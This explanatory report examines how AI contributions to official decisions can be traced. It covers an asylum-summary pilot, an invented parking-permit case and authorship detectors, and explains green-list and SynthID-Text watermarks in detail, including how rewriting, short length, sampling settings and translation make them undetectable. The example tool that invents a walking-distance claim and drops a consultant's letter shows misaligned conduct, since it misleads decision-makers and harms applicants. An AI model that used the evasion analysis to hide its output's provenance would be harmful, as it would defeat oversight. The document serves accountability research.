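# Tracing AI contribution through decision chains when text is paraphrased and merged

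## What it means to trace an AI contribution to a decision

Many official decisions now rely on text that an AI system helped write. For example, an AI tool summarizes a long file, an official rewrites the summary, a colleague pastes it into a memo, and a manager who may never have opened the file makes the decision. A decision chain is the series of people and tools that use one another's outputs and whose work ends in a decision. Tracing an AI contribution means working back through the chain to find which parts of the text, the reasoning or the outcome came from an AI system.

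British asylum casework already has such a chain. The Home Office piloted a tool that writes short summaries of interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for the official who decides the claim. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists read every summary before the pilot's officials could use it, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that the tool had since become part of every asylum decision, and that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

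### The parking application

In a smaller, invented case, a council has to decide whether a woman with a hip condition qualifies for a disabled-parking permit. AI tool A condenses her long medical file into a summary of 400 tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, a short word or a piece of a longer one, so 400 tokens make about 300 English words. A caseworker rewrites the summary and pastes it into a memo, bringing the memo to 2,000 tokens. People wrote the rest of the memo, including an occupational therapist who examined the applicant. AI tool B, from a different provider, polishes the whole memo's language. A manager reads the memo and refuses the application.

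Suppose further that the applicant's file contains the result of one walking test and a later letter from a hospital consultant. In the test, on a good day, she walked 100 metres. The consultant wrote that on most days she has to stop after 30. Tool A's summary omits the letter and includes the claim that she "can walk 100 metres", which no clinician made and which Tool A generalised from the single test.

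### Wording, content and effect

When the council is asked whether AI contributed to the refusal, "contributed" could mean any of three things, each of which can occur without the others. A contribution in wording is words that an AI system chose and that remain in the final text. A contribution in content is facts, reasons or proposals that came from an AI system, even if they have since been reworded. A contribution in effect is the difference the AI output made to what the manager decided.

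If the caseworker writes "she manages about a hundred metres on foot", the claim is still tool A's, even though every word is the caseworker's own. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) gives the example of a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis an AI proposed. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi et al., 2026) tested whether this kind of borrowing can be detected. Seventeen computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the stories themselves. Pangram 4, a commercial detector of AI prose, flagged 8% of the results. The team's own detector, which works from an outline of a text's points and ignores its phrasing, flagged 68%. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models on stories from the same set.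 Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas in 98% of them and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

Borrowed content can leave a trace, but evidence from story plots may not carry over to one sentence about walking distance, which a clinician might equally have written. Even a verdict of "AI ideas" would not identify tool A as the source. Peer reviews are closer to the council's problem because the question arises sentence by sentence. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, trained classifiers to sort review sentences by whether the insight came from a person, an AI system or both. The F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from about 90% to about 60% once the researchers removed stylistic cues. Much of the classifiers' apparent ability to detect AI content had therefore come from recognising AI wording.

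The occupational therapist's report is the reverse case, because Tool B rewrites her sentences but the finding remains hers. Rajendhran and colleagues pooled 12 benchmarks in which an AI system had made surface changes to human text. Pangram 4 labelled 43.8% of those documents human and IdeaLens labelled 94.7% human, which is roughly what one would expect if Pangram 4 follows wording and IdeaLens follows content.

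Polishing can also add content. Zou and colleagues had three models paraphrase human peer reviews, then had GPT-4o compare each new sentence with the original review. GPT-4o classified between 5.5% and 8.8% of the sentences as insights with no support in the human text. At that rate, tool B would add four to six new points to a seventy-sentence memo. The estimate is rough, since the paraphrasing models included older ones and a model did the judging, but the council could not assume that a "language only" step left the substance unchanged.

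An AI tool can affect a decision without leaving any trace in the text. Suppose the manager would have granted the permit after reading the consultant's letter. Tool A then changed the outcome by omitting a paragraph. But the refusal letter could be a standard form with two sentences that the manager typed, neither of which mentions 100 metres, so no test of its wording would reveal the omission.

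There is fair evidence that summaries shift emphasis in ways that could matter. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025) that small and now dated models changed the sentiment of their source in about a fifth of summaries. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, created a gender-swapped copy of each, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference by gender. Both were 2024 models, so the numbers are out of date, but the method still applies, as does the finding that two tools of the same generation can treat identical files quite differently. Neither study measured whether the summaries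 affected anyone's decisions.

AI wording and content can also be present without affecting the decision. If the applicant had failed to prove that she lived in the area, the manager would have refused her application regardless of what the memo contained. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on algorithmic risk scores given to judges and concluded that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the asylum pilot, none of the officials the Home Office interviewed felt that the summary had influenced them. That is weaker evidence, because people can report what they noticed but not what they would have decided from a different document.

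Some cases are borderline. Kim and colleagues separate direct contributions, where an AI system's output contains a requirement, from indirect influence, where the output prompts a person to state one. If tool A's summary leads the caseworker to call the applicant and ask how far she walks, the answer is the applicant's content. The summary caused the question, so any influence it had on the outcome counts as effect.

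### What each step does to the text

Between tool A's summary and the manager's desk the text goes through several operations, and they differ in what they preserve.

| Operation | What it involves | Wording that remains | Content that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Moving text unchanged | All | All, though the surrounding context may go |
| Light editing | Correcting spelling, grammar and a few word choices | Most | Nearly all |
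| Paraphrase | Restating the same meaning in new words or sentence structures | Little beyond names, figures and fixed terms | Most, if the paraphrase is faithful |
| Summary | Replacing a text with a shorter one | Little, unless the summary lifts whole sentences | Only the selected points, sometimes with new emphasis |
| Translation | Restating a text in another language | None beyond names and figures | Most |
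| Merging | Combining two or more sources into one text | All if someone pastes, less if someone rewrites | Most, but the boundaries between sources can vanish |

The caseworker paraphrases tool A's summary, then merges it into the memo. If the caseworker had pasted the summary unchanged, A's words would have made up a fifth of the memo. After the rewrite the share is smaller, and nobody can calculate it from the memo alone. "Polishing" has no fixed place in the table, because tool B might correct six commas or recast every sentence in response to the same instruction from the council.

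Even early language models could remove much of an author's recognizable style by paraphrasing a text once. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven sources, one human and six language models, had written a text. Its F1 score dropped from 0.77 to 0.33 after ChatGPT paraphrased the texts once, and to 0.29 after two more rounds. The paraphrasing changed style much more than content. When the researchers instead counted ChatGPT as the correct answer for the paraphrased texts, the score hardly fell, because ChatGPT had left its own style in them. For the council, this means a test of the finished memo is more likely to detect tool B, which worked on the text last and perhaps contributed nothing of substance, than tool A, whose claim decided the matter.

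### Keys, thresholds and error rates

Some AI providers watermark their models' text with a statistical pattern in word choice that readers do not notice. A secret key, in practice a long random number, determines the pattern. A detector needs that key to test for the watermark, so it cannot use tool A's key to find tool B's words.

Watermark tests and other detectors usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the AI contribution that the test flags, and the detection rate is the share of texts with the contribution that it flags. A detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate, since a test that flags every text has a detection rate of 100%. Rajendhran and colleagues used the usual method of fixing the false positive rate first. They ran the detector on about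 80,000 documents that they assumed were written by humans and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false positives but missed more texts with the AI contribution.

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if AI contributions are rare. Say a council checks 1,000 memos with a test that flags 80% of those containing AI wording and 1% of those without it. If 100 memos contain AI wording, the test flags 80 of them and 9 of the others, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If only 10 contain it, the test flags 8 of them and about 10 of the others, so more than half the flags are wrong.

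The best current detectors wrongly flag far less than 1% of ordinary human prose. On 9,687 English documents of reliably human origin, Desai and colleagues found that the newer Pangram 4.1 flagged none as AI prose and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Their paper also shows that whether a flag counts as correct depends heavily on the definition of AI prose. The benchmarks they used count any human text that has passed through a language model, including one set in which the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only beyond a certain amount of editing. If tool B lightly polished the council's memo, a flag would be correct under the benchmarks' definition but a false positive under Pangram's, and better detectors will not settle which definition a council should use.

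### Evidence in the text and records beside it

Watermarks, style and recognisable ideas are evidence inside the text, so someone who has only the refusal letter can at least try to test for them. Other evidence is kept outside the text, such as saved versions, prompt logs and notes of who pasted what. A lineage record is a stored account of which inputs, tools and people produced each version. It can remain usable however much the text is reworded, but only if someone kept it and it stayed attached to the case.

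Some facts about how a text was written can be learned only from records. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, points out that correcting a word can produce the same change in the text as deleting it and then independently generating a replacement. *Humanly* (2026), a paper on a writing environment that logs its users' work, similarly notes that a detector given only the final document cannot distinguish a human draft polished by AI from an AI draft edited by a person.

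*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) examines scores that estimate the human share of a text from how well the writer's prompt predicts it. The same articles averaged 85% human or 15% human depending only on which prompt was on record. A precise-looking percentage can therefore be no more reliable than the record it is based on. The council also can't simply ask the caseworker afterwards. Xiao cites an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people, after one week, misremembered whether ideas and text had come from AI, and their accuracy fell most where human and AI work had been mixed.

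### Who needs which answer

A reviewer who checks the memo before the refusal goes out mainly needs to know where its content came from, and who supplied the wording hardly matters to her. If she knows that "can walk 100 metres" came from tool A, she can open the file and look for its basis. The asylum summaries gave no references to the transcript, and some officials told the Home Office that they saved little time as a result.

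An auditor looks at hundreds of cases and can tolerate errors in individual ones if the error rate is known. Tests of wording may be enough to estimate how often AI text enters the council's memos. To learn whether that text alters outcomes, the auditor would need to compare decisions made with and without it. Ordinary disclosure statements help with neither task. As Xexéo (2026) observes in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, they usually indicate whether someone used AI but rarely how, where, or with what review of the output. An oversight trigger is a rule that requires review, disclosure or a stop once AI involvement reaches a stated condition. It would be too vague in the same way unless its drafters specified whether the condition concerns wording, content or effect.

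The applicant wants to know whether the refusal rests on a mistake that she can correct. In an opinion on the asylum tool commissioned by Open Rights Group, three barristers argue that claimants have a right to know that officials use AI and to receive the summaries, partly because claimants are well placed to correct errors in them (EIN, *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*). The woman in the parking case, for example, would notice at once that the consultant's letter was missing.

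The applicant might not have to prove that the omission changed the result. In *Staffordshire County Council (24 011 786)*, a case about a disabled-parking badge, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against English councils, said the role was to examine whether the council followed the correct process, not whether the applicant was eligible. In *London Borough of Tower Hamlets (23 018 987)* (2024), the council was at fault for not sending all of the applicant's medical evidence to its expert assessor, and it offered a fresh assessment. An AI summary that drops a hospital letter similarly keeps evidence from the person who decides. To show that this happened, the applicant needs the summary and a record of what the manager had in front of him, and testing the refusal letter's wording would provide neither.

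## How a text watermark records AI wording

A text watermark is evidence that an AI system contributed wording. The system often has several acceptable next words, and its provider can use a secret key to determine which one appears. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text matches the choices determined by the key more often than chance would produce. Because the record consists of the words themselves, it exists as soon as tool A writes its summary, stays with the summary when someone pastes it elsewhere, and weakens as the caseworker replaces A's words.

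### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the scheme that is easiest to understand. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since chosen other methods, but the arithmetic of its green list explains much of what their watermarks can and cannot do.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The sampling software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues changed the scores before the draw. Their software uses a hash function to turn the preceding token into a fixed but random-looking number. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. The same preceding token always yields the same two lists, so a detector can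 rebuild them from the finished text without the model or the prompt. If the provider mixes a secret key into the hash, only someone with the key can rebuild the lists.

With δ = 2, a green word that was as likely as a red one appears 88% of the time. A red word with a 99% chance still appears 93% of the time, so the watermark mostly affects choices between words with similar probabilities. A stricter version of the scheme banned red words outright, which could prevent a model that had just written "Barack" from writing "Obama".

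To test a text, the detector counts its green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens and γ is the share of green tokens expected in text whose writer knew nothing of the lists. The top line is the surplus of green tokens. The bottom line is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text, so z measures how many standard deviations the text lies above chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000.

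Suppose tool A's 400-token summary carries such a mark, with γ = 0.5, and 75% of its tokens are green. The detector finds 300 green tokens, compared with the 200 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 10, so z = 10, far beyond anything chance would produce. The real scheme performed about as well. In 200-token passages, Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of the passages passed the threshold. The misses were mostly passages in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

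Now the caseworker rewrites the summary at the same length, and only 30% of the tokens still carry usable signal. Those 120 tokens contribute 90 green ones. The other 280 are green half the time, like tokens in any human text, and contribute 140. The average total of 230 gives z = 3, below the threshold of 4, though roughly one such rewrite in seven would score above 4 by chance.

The same calculation works for any text. If s is the share of tokens with usable signal and p is the green rate among them, the expected score is

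z = s√T (p − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ))

The score is proportional to s but grows only with the square root of the length, so a text that has lost half its signal must be four times as long to score the same. In the caseworker's version, z is 0.15√T, which reaches the threshold of 4 at about 711 tokens. At that length the test would still miss about half of such texts, because their average score would equal the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch about half of the 400-token rewrites, but it would raise the false positive rate about fortyfold, to 1.3 in 1,000. Human text pasted around the summary lowers s just as rewriting does.

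The false positive rate also assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true when phrases repeat. If "mobility assessment" happens to be a green pair, a human-written memo that uses the phrase thirty times will contain thirty green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues correct for this by counting each repeated sequence only once, which matters for council documents full of stock phrases.

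### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) keeps the hashing of preceding words but replaces the green list with a knockout tournament.

The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used four preceding tokens in its experiments. Anthropic has disclosed only that Claude's watermark uses "a few words". For each round of the tournament, the seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a random-looking bit, 0 or 1. The software draws candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and ties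 are settled at random. The winners go on to the next round, which uses new bits, and the winner of the final round is added to the text.

Say tool A has written "The applicant has" and needs an adjective to go before "difficulty climbing stairs". It has four plausible candidates.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Bit in round 1 | Bit in round 2 | Probability after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
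| considerable | 40% | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| significant | 30% | 1 | 0 | 22.5% |
| substantial | 20% | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| great | 10% | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |

Suppose the draw produces each word once and pairs "considerable" with "significant" and "great" with "substantial". In the first round, "significant" and "substantial" each have a 1, so they win their matches. In the final, "substantial" has a 1 and "significant" has a 0, so tool A writes "substantial".

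Another draw might have included "considerable" twice and left out "great", so the last column of the table averages over every possible draw. In each round, a word's new probability is its old one multiplied by (1 + g − r), where g is the word's bit and r is the combined probability of all words whose bit is 1. In round 1, r is 0.5, so "substantial" rises from 20% to 30%, and in round 2 it rises to 45%. A tournament of L rounds needs 2^L candidates (*MirrorMark*, 2026), and *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) gives 30 rounds as the default. Drawing over a billion candidates for every word would be impractical, but applying the formula 30 times takes little computation.

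"Substantial" becomes more likely only under this key and after these particular words. With two equally likely words and a single round, each word keeps its 50% chance if their bits match. If the bits differ, the word with the 1 appears 75% of the time, but the 1 is equally likely to fall on either word, so both average 50% over all keys. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem that averaging over keys leaves each word's probability unchanged, for any set of probabilities and any number of rounds. The green list does not guarantee this. With δ = 2, a word with a 99% chance loses six percentage points when it is red and the other word is green, and gains less than one in the opposite case, so on average the model writes it less often.

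*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that a watermarked model will sometimes pick a less precise word because the algorithm favours it. This can happen in a single sentence, but the theorem implies that an unmarked model, which picks words using random numbers, would choose the less precise word just as often. This holds only for the setting that leaves average probabilities unchanged. Dathathri and colleagues also offer a setting that makes the mark easier to detect but somewhat reduces quality. Anthropic says Claude's watermark changes only the source of the randomness.

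At each position in the text, the detector recomputes the seed from the key and the preceding tokens and looks up the bits of the token there. It then averages the bits over all rounds and positions. Unmarked text averages about one half. A slightly higher average can be enough to detect the watermark because there are so many bits. With 30 rounds per token, 400 tokens give 12,000 bits, and an average of 0.52 is 4.4 standard deviations above chance. Early rounds provide the most evidence because the candidates in later rounds are more alike. Dathathri and colleagues therefore also use a weighted average that counts early rounds more heavily. According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), this gives a higher detection rate at the same false positive rate.

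When the same run of preceding tokens comes up again, SynthID-Text draws the next token without the watermark, as Desyatirikov (2026) explains in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. Otherwise the watermark would push the model towards the same continuation each time a phrase recurred. How a provider implements this rule can matter. When Desyatirikov changed an open model's software to treat the user's prompt as text already seen, passages the model copied from the prompt came out unmarked. Whether Claude works this way is unknown. If tool A did, any lines it copied from the medical file would carry no mark.

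### Why the signal fades faster than the words

Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, scores the sentence "The weather today is cold and gray" with three rounds of bits. Replacing "today" with "now" and "gray" with "overcast" lowers the average from above 2 bits per token to about 1.7, below the example's threshold of 2. For simplicity, the illustration changes the scores of only the two replaced words. With a hash of the four preceding tokens, the score would fall further, because replacing "today" alone would also change the seed for "is", "cold", "and" and "gray". The model would still have chosen those four words, but the detector would look up the wrong bits for them, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

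A token therefore carries usable signal only if it and the h preceding tokens used in the hash all survive. If each token survives an edit independently with probability q, the share of signal left is about q^(h+1). If the caseworker keeps 90% of tool A's tokens, the green-list scheme, with h = 1, retains 81% of its signal, and a scheme with h = 4 retains 59%. If half the tokens survive, the figures are 25% and 3%. The caseworker whose rewrite left 30% of the signal would have kept 55% of the tokens under the first scheme and 79% under the second.

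A watermark based on a shorter context would survive editing better, but pairs of words recur far more often than runs of five. As with stock phrases, the detector would have to discount more repeated sequences and, in SynthID-Text, the generator would leave more positions unmarked.

Scattered edits remove more of the signal than the same amount of editing in one block. A caseworker who rewrites the first half of the summary from scratch and leaves the second half alone also keeps 50% of the tokens. With h = 4, only the first four tokens of the surviving half lose their context, so 196 of the original 400 still count. This leaves 49% of the signal, compared with 3% after scattered edits. The number of words changed is therefore a poor guide to whether a watermark remains, and measured survival rates depend heavily on the kind of editing.

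### Text that takes little mark

A tournament can record something only when different words meet in it. If a word plays against itself, the key decides nothing and the winner's bit is a coin flip. If two different words meet, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time. In the first round, the winner's average bit is therefore

1/2 + 1/4 × (the chance that two draws give different words)

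For the four adjectives, that chance is 70% and the average bit is 0.675. When one word has a 99% probability and its only alternative has 1%, the chance is about 2% and the average is 0.505. The second kind of token carries about 1/35 as much evidence as the first. Since the score grows with the square root of the length, a text made only of such tokens would need to be more than a thousand times as long to get the same score.

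This is why factual text contains so little of the watermark. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Code is similar because a different token would often break the program, though comments leave more room. In the parking case, the most important claim could hold little of the watermark, because once tool A began reporting the walking test, "100" and "metres" were close to forced. Most of the summary's watermark would be in the incidental wording around the claim, so a caseworker who copied only the claim into the memo would leave nearly all of the watermark behind.

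Short text contains too few word choices to give strong evidence of a watermark. Under the green-list assumptions used above, z is 0.5√T for untouched text, so a 25-token sentence scores 2.5 on average and a text needs 64 tokens to average 4. OpenAI has published detection rates for its own watermark, textGrain, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, with substantially lower rates for mathematics, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The EU's code of practice calls for marks only on generated text longer than 200 tokens. The two sentences the manager typed into the refusal letter would be too short to test even if an AI system had written them.

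Proofreading leaves little watermark for a related reason. When an AI system returns a person's text with its errors corrected, it generates every token again but has a real choice of token only at the corrections. The green-list formula gives a z of about 0.2 if tool B corrects 20 tokens of the 2,000-token memo, and about 22 if it rewrites every sentence.

Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word. If the consultant had written in Polish and the council had used Claude to translate the letter, the English version would be strongly marked even though every fact in it came from the consultant.

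### Who marks text and who can check it

Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. The other large providers followed in 2026, when EU rules on marking AI-generated text took effect.

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and applies it to every task worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit it by region. It marks even standard editing such as grammar correction, which EU law does not require (The Next Web, 2026). By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from the old Claude Opus 3 to the current Fable 5.2. Nearly all of them also watermark text when used through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature,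 which controls how random the choice of words is. A developer who lowered the temperature to get more consistent summaries could lose the mark without noticing.

OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 5 October 2026 it said it would add textGrain over the following weeks to eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, for users in the EU. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for selected models, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Most recently, on 2 December, the French company Mistral published a design named Keyrings. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

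In an English council, whether AI text was marked would depend on the tool. A caseworker who used ChatGPT directly would get unmarked text by default, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU, while one who used a current Claude model would get marked text. If a supplier had built the tool on OpenAI's models, marking would depend on a setting that the council might not know about.

Checking text for a watermark is harder than adding one, because the providers control the detectors. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups, and to selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Its detector reports only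 whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and gives no information about the user or the prompt. The parking applicant could not use either detector herself, and the council does not obviously qualify for either.

Outsiders without the key have little means of checking for a watermark. Desyatirikov ran a published watermark test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is marked, and the test found nothing in ten configurations. A redesigned test found that the model's word choices shifted with the preceding digits, as they would under a keyed watermark. Two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time showed no such shift. The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and the refusals clustered around particular digits. After Anthropic began marking the other two models, one of them showed a similar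 shift with no refusals. That makes a watermark the more likely explanation, but the testing took thousands of queries and examined a model rather than a particular memo.

In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) conclude that when detectors are private, outside auditors must rely on the provider's interface or its word. They add that providers that replace their keys need to keep the old ones available for checking older text. An applicant who appealed two years after the refusal would depend on tool A's provider having kept its old keys.

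### What a detected or missing mark means

According to Anthropic, a detected mark indicates that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point, but it "cannot distinguish 'Claude wrote this' from 'Claude heavily edited this.'" This is because tool B makes thousands of word choices under its key when it rewords the therapist's findings sentence by sentence, just as many as if it had invented the findings. Claude may also have translated, summarised or converted someone else's text, and people may have later changed the result or combined it with other material.

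A strong score also does not mean that the AI share is large. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical paper on textGrain, told China Science Daily that a watermark can serve as a lead but cannot directly establish how much of a passage is human and how much is AI (Fan Xiaoli, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Under the green-list formula, for example, a text in which 30% of the tokens carry usable signal at a green rate of 0.75 has the same expected score as one in which 15% carry it at a green rate of 1. Estimating the AI share therefore requires further assumptions about how strongly the original was marked.

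A missing mark is even weaker evidence. Anthropic says Claude's text may have no detectable mark if it is very short, has been heavily edited, paraphrased or translated, has been mixed into other writing, or was produced before Anthropic had added watermarking. Desyatirikov found Claude Haiku 4.5 listed as unmarked on 23 September 2026 and as marked by 8 November. If tool A ran on Haiku 4.5, a September summary might have no mark even if nobody had edited it, so the council would need to know the model and the date to interpret a negative result. A search for Claude's mark would also find nothing in a summary by Gemini, which has a different key.

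Testing with several providers' keys would close that gap but add false positives. If three detectors each flag 1% of unmarked texts and their errors are independent, about 3% of purely human memos will trigger at least one. Phan and colleagues recommend that providers report the false positive rate for the full set of keys in use. They also argue that the evidence should be stronger when more depends on it. By that standard, a score that justifies a second look at the parking memo might be far too weak to support a formal finding about its author.

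## How far watermarks survive paraphrase, summary and translation

The caseworker example assumed that 30% of the tokens keep usable signal after rewriting. In 2023, researchers began measuring how much signal survives real rewriting. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues to their green-list paper, found that after people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

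A text that reaches the threshold for that rate, z = 4.26, at 800 tokens scores about 0.15√T, where T is the number of tokens, the same as the caseworker's version. The score rises with length, so the watermark is easier to detect in long documents, but tool A's summary is only half as long.

Claude's and Gemini's watermarks are versions of SynthID-Text, not green lists. In tests published in 2026, SynthID-Text's survival rate after rewriting ranged from almost zero to 96%.

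### SynthID-Text after one rewrite

Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMARK*, ran the test closest to ordinary office editing. They had two open models write passages of up to 256 tokens, then gave GPT-4.1-mini a plain request to rewrite them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in at least 99% of the original passages and in 24% to 44% of the rewritten ones, depending on the model and the kind of text. It detected the watermark in 10% to 25% of passages after a heavier rewrite, and in 13% to 53% after translation into Chinese and back.

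The green list did better in the same test, scoring 56% to 78% after the plain rewrite. However, it pushes the model harder towards the words on its list, which lowers the quality of the text. When GPT-4.1-mini ranked the texts without being told their origin, it placed green-list text below unmarked text in every setting and SynthID-Text above it.

Tamim and Khan (2026) reached a much bleaker result in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, where they tested whether watermark evidence could meet the standards of American courts. Gemma 2 wrote 30 texts of 50 tokens each with an open-source version of SynthID-Text, and a small Qwen model paraphrased them repeatedly. Of 59 paraphrases whose originals the detector had flagged, 58 lost the watermark. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%.

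At the other extreme, *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* reports that the watermark was still detectable in 85% to 91% of texts after DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, rewrote them.

| Study | Text scored | Rewriting | Threshold | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | Up to 256 tokens | Plain rewrite by GPT-4.1-mini | 1% false positives | 99–100% | 24–44% |
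| Huo and colleagues | Up to 256 tokens | English to Chinese and back | 1% false positives | 99–100% | 13–53% |
| *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* | 300 tokens | Paraphrase by DIPPER | 1% false positives | 100% | 85–91% |
| *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* | 300 tokens | English to French and back | 1% false positives | 100% | 94–96% |
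| Tamim and Khan | 50 tokens | Paraphrase by Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fixed score of 0.53 | 6 of 30 texts | 1 of 59 paraphrases of those six |

### Why the results disagree

The bleak result is mostly due to the short length of the texts. With the default 30 rounds, a 50-token text gives the detector 1,500 bits, compared with 7,680 for a 256-token text. Tamim and Khan's detector classed a text as marked if its average bit was above 0.53, unmarked if it was below 0.47, and "uncertain" if it was in between. Before any paraphrasing, 24 of the 30 marked texts were uncertain, so all 59 paraphrases came from the other six. Of the 58 "lost" marks, 56 had moved only as far as "uncertain". The experiment is good evidence that 50 tokens are too few to test, but it provides little evidence about how rewriting affects the watermark in a full page.

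The false alarms have a similar cause. In unmarked text, the average bit varies more when the text is short. At 50 tokens its standard deviation is about 0.013, so a score of 0.53 is 2.3 standard deviations above chance, and roughly 1% of human texts would exceed it. At 256 tokens the same score is more than five standard deviations above. The measured false alarm rate, 5.4%, is higher than this calculation predicts, perhaps because the detector gave extra weight to the early rounds, which leaves fewer bits to average over. A council that used the same threshold score for long memos and two-sentence letters would get most of its false alarms from the letters.

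Several settings favoured the watermark in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. The hash used only one preceding token, so scattered edits removed less of the signal than they would with a longer window. The models sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which gives a stronger mark than the 0.7 that Huo and colleagues used. DIPPER has separate controls for how many words to change and how much to reorder, and half of the paraphrases were made with the word control at zero.

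Two other groups used DIPPER and detected watermarks far less often. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, detected SynthID-Text in 19% of paraphrased texts from one small model and 22% from another, at a false positive rate of 1%. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, never detected it in more than 6%. Both papers propose their own watermark and include SynthID-Text as a rival, and some of their figures for rivals are hard to reconcile. After the Pegasus paraphraser had reworded web text from the model OPT-1.3B, Li and colleagues detected the green-list mark in 1% of texts, while Gumma and colleagues detected it in 72%. A gap that large must come from the set-up, not the watermark, so it is safer to compare results within a study than between studies.

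Based on these results, a reasonable estimate is that detectors catch between a tenth and a half of watermarked passages of about 250 tokens after a chat model rewrites them once. At that rate, a council could use a positive result but could infer almost nothing from a negative one.

All of these tests used open-source code and models that the researchers could run themselves. None covers the live watermarks of Claude or ChatGPT, and Tamim and Khan say they cannot draw conclusions about Google's production system either. For OpenAI's textGrain, Rijo reported that detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words change. For comparison, a scheme with a four-token window would keep about 24% of its signal after scattered changes of that size.

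### When one rewrite follows another

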